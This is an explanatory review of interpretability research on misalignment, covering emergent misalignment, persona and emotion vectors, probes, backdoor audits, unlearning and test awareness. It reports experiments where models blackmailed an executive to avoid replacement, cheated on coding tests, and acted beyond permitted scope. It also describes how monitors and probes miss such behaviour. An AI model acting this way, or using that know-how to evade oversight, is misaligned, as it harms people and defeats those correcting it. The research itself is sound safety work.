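Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions.

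A team at OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with incorrect advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, for example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. To look for the cause, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model:

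1. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen.
2. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features.
3. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10 percent of the answers incoherent.
4. They steered the fine-tuned models away from each of the ten, to see whether misalignment fell, and read the texts on which each feature was most active.

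The strongest feature, which the researchers call the "toxic persona", is active on speech by morally questionable characters. Several others respond to kinds of sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice. Steering towards the toxic persona made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the ones who would give it. On this account, the model also starts to misbehave in other ways because those characters do.

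The ten features don't all have the same effect. The toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas a satire feature produced factual errors. Obviously wrong advice mainly activated two sarcasm features, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehavior quite matched that of a model steered with a single feature. These results suggest that the misbehavior has several causes that tend to occur together. A developer who suppressed only the toxic persona might still have a model that gives wrong answers.

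Monitoring the toxic persona feature gave early warning of misalignment. The feature's activity rose when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the standard tests detected misalignment only at 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tests, which scored zero on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive. However, it was barely active in models fine-tuned on human-written answers, even though some of these models gave harmful and slightly garbled replies. The researchers think this was a different effect, but a monitor that tracked only the toxic persona would have missed these harmful replies.

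### One direction shared across models

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, looked for a single direction in fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B. They averaged a misaligned model's activations over its harmful answers and subtracted the average over its harmless ones:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Adding *v* made the ordinary model misaligned, and removing it made many different fine-tuned models more aligned. The directions from models trained on different datasets were also similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. These results suggest that the misalignment has one common cause and that the dot product of the activation with *v* could serve as a simple monitor for it.

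The list of features and the single direction are easier to reconcile than they look. Because an SAE rebuilds activations as sums of feature directions, the difference between the two averages is, apart from reconstruction error and any part the SAE treats as constant,

$$v \approx \sum_i \big(\bar{z}_{i,\text{harmful}} - \bar{z}_{i,\text{harmless}}\big)\,D_i,$$

where *z̄<sub>i</sub>* is the average activity of feature *i* and *D<sub>i</sub>* is its direction. Anyone who knows how much each feature's activity changes can calculate *v*. Nobody can work backwards from *v* to the features, because with more features than dimensions, many combinations add up to the same direction. The formula also implies that *v* will be similar across datasets only if they raise the features in similar proportions. In GPT-4o the proportions varied, and insecure code differed most from the rest.

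In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted a direction from each of several fine-tuned models and found that the direction also varies from model to model.

| Model | Fine-tuning datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
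| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and aesthetic tastes rewritten as code | −0.12 |

The format of the data evidently matters as well as its content. The researchers then tried to repair the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48 percent of the time. Removing the misalignment direction found in that model lowered the rate to 1.30 percent, but removing the one found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28 percent. This is one transfer between two models, and it isn't clear why removing a nearly perpendicular direction did so much harm. Still, a developer who removed the insecure-code direction because they believed it was universal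 would have more than tripled the rate of misaligned answers.

Li and colleagues favor the position account. In the original model's activation space, they measured how far each test prompt was from the average of the fine-tuning prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer was, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A developer could therefore estimate, before any fine-tuning, which prompts will get dangerous answers. The correlation is probably weaker for individual prompts, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the best layer for each model.

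They also use distance to argue against the persona account. They reason that if fine-tuning simply gave a model an evil character, a model told to act evil should show the same pattern. On average it didn't (the correlation was −0.08), but results varied widely between models. With an evil prompt, the correlation was −0.66 for Olmo, close to its −0.65 after fine-tuning, but +0.69 for Gemma. The comparison therefore counts against the persona account only in some models.

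Models that learned from bad advice provide better evidence of a common mechanism. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on harmful medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. In each copy, they picked the five attention heads that moved activations most along the misalignment direction. Three of the five were the same in all three copies. They replaced the outputs of each copy's five heads with those of the same heads in the original model.

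| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts. All three datasets also consist of advice, and Li and colleagues found similar directions for that format, so we can't tell whether a model trained on insecure code would use the same heads. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts more doubt on stable internal signs of any kind. In its experiments, internal representations shifted back and forth throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

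No one has shown that the persona features and the shared direction are equivalent. They come from different models, so the results establish only that both concern the same behaviour. A direct test would extract both from one fine-tuned model, remove the direction, and check whether the misbehaviour that the features predict remains. Until someone does this, a developer who wants to use a direction would be wise to extract it from the model they will use it on, and to monitor several features as well. A similar question applies to refusal, which researchers have described both as one direction and as a many-dimensional cone.

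### The Assistant Axis

Chatbots normally answer as a helpful assistant, but they can play other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how far a model is from its usual character at a given moment. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a swarm. For each character, they asked 240 questions under each of five instructions to play the role, which gave 1,200 answers. They then averaged the activations over the answers that fitted the role to get that character's vector.

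In all three models, the main direction of variation among these vectors ran from fantastical characters such as bards to sober ones such as reviewers, with the ordinary assistant close to the sober end. The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the ordinary assistant minus the average of the character vectors. When the researchers steered the models away from the assistant end, the models more often claimed to be someone else. For example, Qwen, playing an economist, said it was born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma began writing mystical prose.

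To see how a model's position changes during a conversation, the researchers had other language models play users. Coding and writing kept the models near the assistant end. Emotional conversations and discussions of AI consciousness moved them away from it, which sometimes led to harmful responses. In one conversation, Llama eventually encouraged a distressed simulated user's thoughts of suicide.

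Lu and colleagues call this "persona drift", but they conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the user's latest message. The content of that message predicted the position fairly well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but barely predicted the change since the model's previous answer (R² of 0.10). Although "drift" suggests a gradual slide, a model may move a long way in one turn, so a monitor should check every answer.

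Their remedy is to limit movement along the axis, which they call activation capping:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0\big).$$

Here *v* is the axis, scaled to length one, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the activation's position on it, and τ is the minimum position. If the position is 3 and the minimum is 5, the formula adds 2*v* and brings the position up to 5. If the position is already 7, nothing changes. Ordinary steering shifts every activation by the same amount, including those already above the minimum.

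The researchers tested capping on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a character willing to help with harmful requests. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model. Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful responses by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall scores on four capability benchmarks. Roughly a quarter to a third of the attacks would still work. The researchers chose the layers and the minimum based on results from these tests, so capping may work less well against new attacks.

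Position on the axis only partly predicts harmful behaviour. In tests on Qwen, the researchers first asked the model to play a character and then made a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied with the request, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant end, yet the demons were more harmful. Answers near the assistant end very rarely led to harm, so the axis is more useful for identifying safe cases than dangerous ones.

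A correlation of this size also doesn't prove that the axis is a continuous scale. Two separate groups, here "assistant" and "someone else", could produce the same correlation, as they can in psychology questionnaires. Capping would help in either case, because it keeps activations on the assistant's side. Lu and colleagues think a single straight line probably doesn't represent the assistant. They also expect some of the assistant's character to be stored in the model's weights, where measuring activations would not reveal it.

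### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) had treated traits separately, with one vector each for evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait. Each vector is again the difference between two averages, one with the trait and one without. Developers can use a vector to watch for its trait, suppress the trait by steering, or keep it from growing during fine-tuning.

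The two approaches lead to different monitors. With persona vectors, a developer sets a threshold for each trait and can see which one has risen, but gets no warning about traits nobody listed. The Assistant Axis gives a single number that may respond to many kinds of unusual behaviour, including ones nobody thought of, but doesn't show which kind has occurred. It could also miss a fault that fits the assistant's usual character. For example, Llama's ordinary assistant is close to the vectors for "supportive" and "generous", and excessive support is a form of flattery.

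The mathematical relation between the axis and the character vectors is clear. Let *a* be the assistant's average activation and *r<sub>i</sub>* the vector of character *i*, out of *n*. Before the axis is scaled, an activation's position on it is

$$\Big\langle h,\ a - \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i\Big\rangle = \langle h, a\rangle - \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i \langle h, r_i\rangle.$$

One can calculate the position from the readings for the assistant and every character, but can't recover those readings from the position alone, which is why an angel and a demon can look alike on the axis. The link to persona vectors is looser. Lu and colleagues made vectors for 240 traits by a similar method and found that their main direction also separated assistant-like traits from the rest. This shows a related structure, but not that either description can replace the other.

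Even a single trait can be a scale or a pair of features. In later work described in the textbook, researchers extracted ten vectors, one for each end of the five personality dimensions that psychologists commonly use. If a dimension's two vectors point in exactly opposite directions, one scale is enough. Otherwise, a model can move away from one end without moving towards the other, and a monitor that tracked only one vector could miss the movement.

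### Emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) uses both descriptions for one model. For each of 171 emotions, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed the directions along which activations vary most in neutral text. This gave them a vector for each emotion, such as "desperate" or "calm". The researchers stress that these vectors represent concepts of emotions and don't imply that Claude feels anything.

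The main direction of variation among the vectors roughly follows valence (how pleasant an emotion is), and another follows arousal (how intense it is). For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the correlations with the human ratings were 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) had reported a similar structure from SAE features, using thousands of English and Chinese words.

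Sofroniew and colleagues expect that a simple model of word meanings would show much the same arrangement. The statistics of text may be enough to produce this arrangement, as with the circle of weekdays, so it is weak evidence of how Claude uses emotions. The valence and arousal directions account for only 26 and 15 percent of the variation among the vectors, so a map of the two leaves out more than half of it.

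The steering experiments are stronger evidence that the vectors matter. In one test, Claude works as an email assistant at a company and learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, it has to write a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than any honest solution can, but it can cheat by exploiting a pattern in the test data. The table shows how often Claude resorted to blackmail in the first test and cheated in the second. The steering strength was 5 percent of the typical size of an activation.

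| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, the model cheated about 5 percent of the time when strongly steered away from "desperate" and about 70 percent of the time when strongly steered towards it. The blackmail test used an early version of the model because the final version too often recognised that it was being tested. Its results therefore show that steering with the vectors can change the model's behaviour, but they are a poor estimate of how often the released model would blackmail anyone.

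### Named emotions or a region

Desperation is unpleasant and intense, while calm is pleasant and mild. The other steering results make it look unwise to raise an alarm whenever the model's state enters a region that is too unpleasant and too intense, though a developer who saw only the table might do so.

Steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both reduced blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that valence alone can't explain this, because the two emotions are near opposites in valence. Adding arousal as a second score doesn't help much if happiness is the more intense of the two. The emotions are then on opposite sides of the valence-arousal plane, so any weighted sum of the two scores that falls when steering towards one emotion will tend to rise when steering towards the other.

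An alarm for just the unpleasant, intense corner of the map would avoid that difficulty, but anger and nervousness are both in that corner and affected blackmail differently. Steering towards "angry" increased blackmail only up to a point. With stronger steering, the model stopped plotting and exposed the affair to the whole company, which is also harmful but doesn't count as blackmail. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, so too little nervousness was the warning sign for this behaviour. The increase apparently happened because the model became more confident and had fewer moral reservations.

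Whether an emotion is dangerous also depends on the behaviour being considered. Steering towards "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating but increased flattery. Steering towards "happy" or "loving" also increased flattery. When one user claimed to paint the future, a model steered towards "loving" told them that their art was a "profound gift". Steering away from these emotions reduced flattery but made the model harsher. A developer who tried to keep the model in a calm, pleasant region would therefore reduce the risk of blackmail and cheating but increase the risk of flattery.

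Named emotions are the better choice when a developer has a particular behaviour in mind and has tested which vectors affect it. They can also reveal something that isn't visible in the model's output. Claude cheated more when steered towards "desperate", yet its written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation. But an alarm on "desperate" alone would go off too often, because the vector was also active when a user described an eviction notice and when Claude detected that it had used much of its token budget on a long programming job. The vectors mostly follow the emotion relevant to the current passage, not a lasting mood, so a monitor would have to separate the user's text from the model's own and consider what the model is doing at the time.

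Regions are more useful for summarising broad changes. When the researchers compared Claude before and after the training that turned it into an assistant, "brooding" and "gloomy" had become more active, and "playful" and "spiteful" less so. The shift was similar on neutral and distressing prompts. Summarising it as "less pleasant and less intense" is more useful than listing 171 changes, and could help a developer notice an unintended change in a new version.

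Of the cases here, this one comes closest to two descriptions of the same thing, because the researchers calculated the map from the named vectors. Readings for all 171 emotions determine the model's place on the map, but different sets of readings can give the same place. The results for anger and nervousness suggest that the lost detail affects behaviour. A monitor that records only the region loses this detail permanently, so it is more informative to record the named emotions, from which the region can always be calculated later.

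## Detectors and pre-release audits

A monitor turns an activation into a decision, such as whether to flag a user's request. Developers can build one from SAE features, neurons or the whole activation, and compare the results on labelled examples. These comparisons show how useful each description is for monitoring, but they are weaker evidence of whether it is accurate, because an accurate description of a model's concepts can still make a poor detector.

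### SAE features and ordinary probes

An ordinary probe reads the whole activation *h*. It gives each number in *h* a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability that the text has some property:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An SAE probe reads only a small set *S* of dictionary features:

$$p = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i \in S} w_i\,z_i(h) + b\Big).$$

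The feature values *z<sub>i</sub>* are computed from *h*, so an SAE probe can't use any information that isn't also available to the ordinary probe. It could still do better, because a probe with thousands of weights can learn accidental patterns in its training data, and one with twenty meaningful features is less able to.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for this advantage in 113 datasets, under four conditions where it should be easiest to find: few training examples, one answer much rarer than the other, some corrupted labels, or test data unlike the training data. In each condition, SAE probes had a lower average score than logistic regression, the standard way to train an ordinary probe. SAE probes did better on some individual datasets, as one would expect from chance alone with so many. To see whether these better scores were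 useful, the researchers tested whether adding SAE probes would help a developer who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on held-out examples. It did not consistently improve the result.

Some of the tasks were too easy to separate the methods. On one task, every method scored at least 0.99, where 1 is perfect. On a task from GLUE, a standard benchmark of language understanding, scores ranged from 0.551, barely better than guessing, to 0.856.

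The same researchers had published more favourable results a few months earlier. In their summary of the later work, they call its results "substantially more negative" and suggest that an SAE's reconstruction error may be a poor guide to its usefulness. They had also hoped that SAEs would help find misleading correlations and low-quality data, but simple methods did about as well.

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a task closer to real monitoring. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in user prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks, and kept back new jailbreaks for the final test. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. Probes using a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. Probes using about 20 features fitted it and worked on new prompts of a familiar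 kind, but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks.

A developer who tested only familiar prompts would have thought the two detectors interchangeable, but they performed differently on the new jailbreaks. Two further experiments help explain why. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The researchers also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations, which gave it access to every feature at once, and it too did worse than the ordinary probe on the new jailbreaks. The SAE had therefore lost some of the information the ordinary probe used.

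Goodfire disputes the general lesson. Its *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection*, on finding personal information in text, argues that most comparisons may underestimate how well SAEs work in practice because they use well-defined tasks, good labels and test data similar to the training data. This concern is reasonable for benchmarks in general but applies less to these two studies, which deliberately included bad labels and unfamiliar inputs.

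### When a poor detector can be a good description

Because of its results, the DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiments did not test whether SAEs divide activations correctly. Marks argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce detectors that generalise better, because that would also require classifiers to be more reliable when they depend on only a few concepts, which may not be true. Neel Nanda, who worked on the DeepMind study, replied that a slightly lower score would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap means the SAE failed to find the right concept, either because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model or because the SAE is bad.

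Another commenter suggested a third explanation, that the model's concept of harmful intent may differ slightly from the human one the benchmark's labels follow, even though the two nearly always agree. A feature that captured the model's concept exactly would then do worse than a probe trained on the labels. The difference would appear mainly on unusual prompts, where the DeepMind team found it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the probe trained on rebuilt activations could combine features to match the labels and still fell short.

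Despite these objections, the practical advice for someone with good labelled examples is still to train an ordinary probe. For instance, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat on tasks to earn a reward, and describes probes that detect it in real time. The commenter's suggestion matters more for predicting the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request, because that may depend on the model's concept rather than ours.

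Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable when no available data isolate the thing to be detected. For example, one model might report what it thinks is true, and another what it thinks the user believes. Their answers agree whenever the user is right, so a probe trained on such cases could learn to detect either. Someone who understood the features could pick the relevant ones by hand. Marks and colleagues had done this to remove gender from a classifier that guessed professions from biographies, without using gender labels. It later turned out that simply deleting gendered words also worked well, and Marks accepts that this makes the result less impressive. Another participant doubted the problem would often arise in practice, because a team that can put a lot of effort into interpretability can usually put the same effort into collecting better examples.

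### Neurons chosen without labels

Shone and Dunlap tried something close to what Marks recommends. In the second part of their work on neurons, they chose neurons without any labelled examples of the behaviour they wanted to detect. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons, using the passages that activated each neuron most, an automatic description of it, and a readout from the J-lens, a tool that shows which words a neuron's output makes more likely.

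These detectors generally outperform keyword search and text similarity search, but usually not trained classifiers. A developer could therefore use them for a new kind of misuse before anyone has collected examples, then switch to a probe once there are examples to train one. The choice would also depend on which errors matter most.

Neurons chosen this way also work as steering vectors, but a good detector does not always make a good steering vector. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off) in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They steered along a direction built from the questions in earlier Anthropic work, which had found that simple probes can catch models with backdoors. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself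 did better, but a user who suspects a backdoor wouldn't know the trigger.

A likely reason is that the probe relied on differences that the rest of the network doesn't use, which makes its direction useful for monitoring but poorly suited to intervention. *Ghost Hunt* also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers.

### The neurons behind a trained fault

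Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, using models that researchers had deliberately given faults, including backdoors and emergent misalignment. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired during pretraining. This fits the view that training on bad advice strengthens characters a model has already learned, though the neurons alone don't show that a character is the right unit of description. The reuse also means that a description of a neuron written before fine-tuning can help an auditor afterwards.

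The researchers tested this in a blind audit. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, describes 68 small modifications to language models, of which 58 added a hidden behaviour and ten were harmless controls. Some of the modified models had learned false facts, and others gave hints about a secret word but denied it when someone guessed correctly. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, examined each of the 58 models three times with each set of tools.

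| Tools available to the auditor | Hidden behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| Outputs and steering, plus neuron readings | 75% |

One model would bring up Israeli food only in the year 2027. None of the audit's prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times. Directions and neurons evidently provided different information, since adding neuron readings helped an auditor that could already steer along the main directions. The audit didn't test neuron readings without steering, so we can't tell how well they would have done alone.

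The task was also easier in some respects than auditing a new model. The auditor could work from what fine-tuning had changed, whereas a company often has no version of its model that differs only in the suspected fault. The answers could be marked because the researchers knew what was hidden in each model, but Claude Opus 5.5 also did the marking, and it might be lenient towards explanations that resemble its own.

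### Hidden and removed knowledge

Researchers often judge unlearning methods by the model's score on WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so a score of about 25 percent is no better than guessing.

Some of the unlearned models that Shone and Dunlap examined came close to that score when asked to choose a letter. But when the researchers instead compared the probabilities that a model gave to the text of each answer, 14 of 23 models, according to 新智元, still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning.

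The models' internals suggested how this happens. In some models, text about cybersecurity appears to act like a backdoor trigger and disrupt the model's computation. In others, the right answer seems to form in the middle layers, and later layers then suppress it. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test mostly relied on disruption, so a developer who picked the method with the lowest score would have tended to choose one that hides knowledge.

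On the behavioural account, the model can't answer and so poses little risk, while on the internal account, the knowledge is still there for someone to recover. The two accounts aren't cleanly separated, because the count of 14 models comes from output probabilities, which are also a kind of behaviour. A better behavioural test alone showed that the usual test was misleading. Looking inside the models helped explain why, and provided evidence that the higher probabilities weren't just a quirk of the new test.

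Earlier evidence supports this conclusion. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger found in 2024 that models could recover 88 percent of their original accuracy on facts they had supposedly forgotten. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) proposes that existing unlearning methods generally suppress outputs while the hidden layers keep the knowledge. It applies the same criticism to methods that edit SAE features or steer activations. Those methods rely on the knowledge being concentrated in a few places, so they may suppress it without removing it.

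How much the hidden knowledge matters depends on who can reach it. If a company keeps the model on its own servers, most users can only ask it questions, so suppression gives some protection. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can alter the model, and the internal account is the better guide to the risk. The other nine models aren't necessarily safe either, because although the right answer no longer ranked first on most questions, the models may just hide it better.

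### Awareness of being tested

Test scores are also misleading if a model behaves better because it recognises a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs of an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. These actions affected real people and organisations. Newer Claude models behaved better in similar tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from recognising the test. Both explanations fit the behaviour, but only better training would make the models safer in use.

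Steering is one way to separate them. Researchers make a steering vector from prompts that look like tests and similar prompts that look like real use, then subtract it while the model takes the test. If the model then behaves worse, its good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. Anthropic did this in its September 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, using SAE features as well as these vectors. Suppressing them made misaligned behaviour more common in some tests, but the size of the effect depended on the vector or feature. The researchers also steered with random directions to check whether general disruption caused the change.

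It is hard to tell whether such steering works, because nobody knows how a released model would behave if it did not suspect a test. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) built a model so that they knew how it would behave without that suspicion. They trained it on documents stating that it uses type hints, which are optional annotations in Python code, during evaluations but not in real use. The documents also taught it to recognise signs of an evaluation. After further training, the model wrote more type hints when it appeared to be under evaluation. Steering made it write code during evaluations as it would in real use.

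The researchers took their steering vector from the model before this training. This matters because an auditor of a real model would also have to make a vector without knowing exactly what the model had learned to do in tests. But type hints are harmless and easy to count, so the experiment shows that steering can restore a known habit, but not whether it would reveal a model's disposition to deceive.

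A different kind of description was useful in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; \text{description} \;\rightarrow\; \hat{h}.$$

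Training rewards the pair for making *ĥ* close to *h*. During the audit, the descriptions indicated that Claude sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so in its output. An auditor who looked only for written remarks about testing would have missed these cases.

Unlike with a test-awareness vector, nobody has to decide in advance what to look for. The drawback, similar to an SAE's, is that training rewards reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledged this and checked their findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts. In a separate benchmark, agents that could read the descriptions were better at identifying what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

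### One kind of awareness or several

Test awareness seems to have several parts, although subtracting a single vector treats it as one quantity. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that changing test awareness could make models either more or less willing to comply with harmful requests. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* offers a possible reason. When Qwen3-32B mentioned being tested, it sometimes described the request as a test of its ability to follow instructions and sometimes as a test of its boundaries. Its compliance rate was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when it described a test of ability, depending on how the researchers steered it.

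An example with invented numbers shows why this is a problem for auditors. Suppose a model complies with 40 percent of harmful requests when it doesn't suspect a test, 60 percent when it suspects a test of ability, and 25 percent when it suspects a test of its boundaries. If it suspects a test of ability in a fifth of cases and no test in the rest, it complies 44 percent of the time, and steering it to remove all test awareness lowers this to 40 percent. If it instead suspects a test of its boundaries in that fifth, it complies 37 percent of the time, and the same steering raises this to 40 percent. An auditor would conclude that the ordinary test overstated the risk in the first case and understated it in the second.

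A vector that removes only one kind of awareness could give yet another result. Auditors therefore need to check which kind their vector affects before they interpret a change in behaviour.

### Steering that also makes a model friendlier

Another difficulty, which Aranguri and colleagues raised in 2026, is that steering against test awareness may also make a model friendlier. Prompts from real users tend to differ from test prompts in both tone and purpose, so a vector made from the two could easily include both differences.

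This could hide the effect an auditor is looking for. Suppose removing test awareness raises the rate of harmful behaviour by ten points, but the added friendliness lowers it by the same amount. The auditor would see no change and wrongly conclude that the model behaves the same when it doesn't suspect a test. Comparing against a random vector wouldn't prevent this mistake, because a random vector controls for general disruption but is unlikely to make the model friendlier.

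Several meanings can become mixed in one vector. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* studied a related vector, using prompts that told Qwen3.6-27B that either a script or a person would grade its answer. Steering towards the script made the model less agreeable, more manipulative and more willing to take violent actions in simulations. Steering towards the person made it less willing to take violent actions.

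One reader of the study pointed out that the prompts differed in both the grader and the criterion, since the script checked whether an answer was correct while the person judged its overall quality. The reader built a separate vector for each difference and removed from each vector the part it shared with the other. The table shows how often the model caused a death or leaked information in simulated tests, along with two personality scores out of 100. The steered personality scores come from steering towards the script, towards correctness, or, for the random vector, in an arbitrary direction.

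| Vector | Death: away / towards | Leak: away / towards | Agreeableness | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 77 | 19 |
| Original | 14% / 84% | 34% / 92% | 62 | 33 |
| Grader only | 32% / 74% | 82% / 90% | 68 | 42 |
| Criterion only | 22% / 92% | 38% / 92% | 70 | 13 |
| Random | 54% / 36% | 94% / 48% | 78 | 24 |

The original vector, which looks like a single "automated grading" direction, has parts with different effects. The grader part raised power-seeking, while the criterion part lowered it slightly. The criterion part affected leaks much more than the grader part did. The original vector also had a cosine similarity of 0.34 with a vector for a mechanical rather than a warm style, and 0.27 with a vector for benchmarks rather than the real world. Unrelated directions in a space this large usually have a cosine similarity close to zero, so the vector probably also changed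 tone.

Reversing the random vector's sign changed the rate of leaks by 46 points, compared with 58 for the original vector. A single random vector is therefore a weak control, and researchers need many to know how large an effect can arise by chance. For deaths, the original vector's effect was 70 points and the random vector's was 18, so general disruption is a less likely explanation there. The reader ran these tests quickly and on fewer prompts than the original study.

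The choice of baseline also mattered. Another vector came from comparing a human grader with no mention of grading. Steering away from the human grader along this vector did not increase misalignment in the workplace simulations, but steering towards the script along the original vector did. So the harmful effect seems to come from adding the script, not simply from removing the person.

An auditor who worries about friendliness can make a separate vector *f* for it, scaled to length one, and remove its part from the test-awareness vector *v*:

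$$v' = v - \langle v, f\rangle f.$$

Steering with *f* alone would also show how much friendliness contributes. But if the model associates tests with a colder tone, friendliness and test awareness may not be fully separable, and removing *f* will also remove some test awareness. Measuring friendliness after steering is also a useful check, because later layers could still link the two.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

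A company that releases a model has to combine all these kinds of evidence into one judgment. In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. Its February rating had been very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument in October.

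In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. It gives four reasons for the last claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad models, an analysis of how it trained its current models, and an alignment assessment. Interpretability bears mainly on the alignment assessment.

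Anthropic describes the individual reasons in weaker terms than the conclusion, as making such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Let *M* be the hypothesis that a model is severely misaligned and *E<sub>j</sub>* the separate pieces of evidence. Then

$$\frac{P(M \mid E)}{P(\neg M \mid E)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\neg M)} \prod_j \frac{P(E_j \mid M)}{P(E_j \mid \neg M)}.$$

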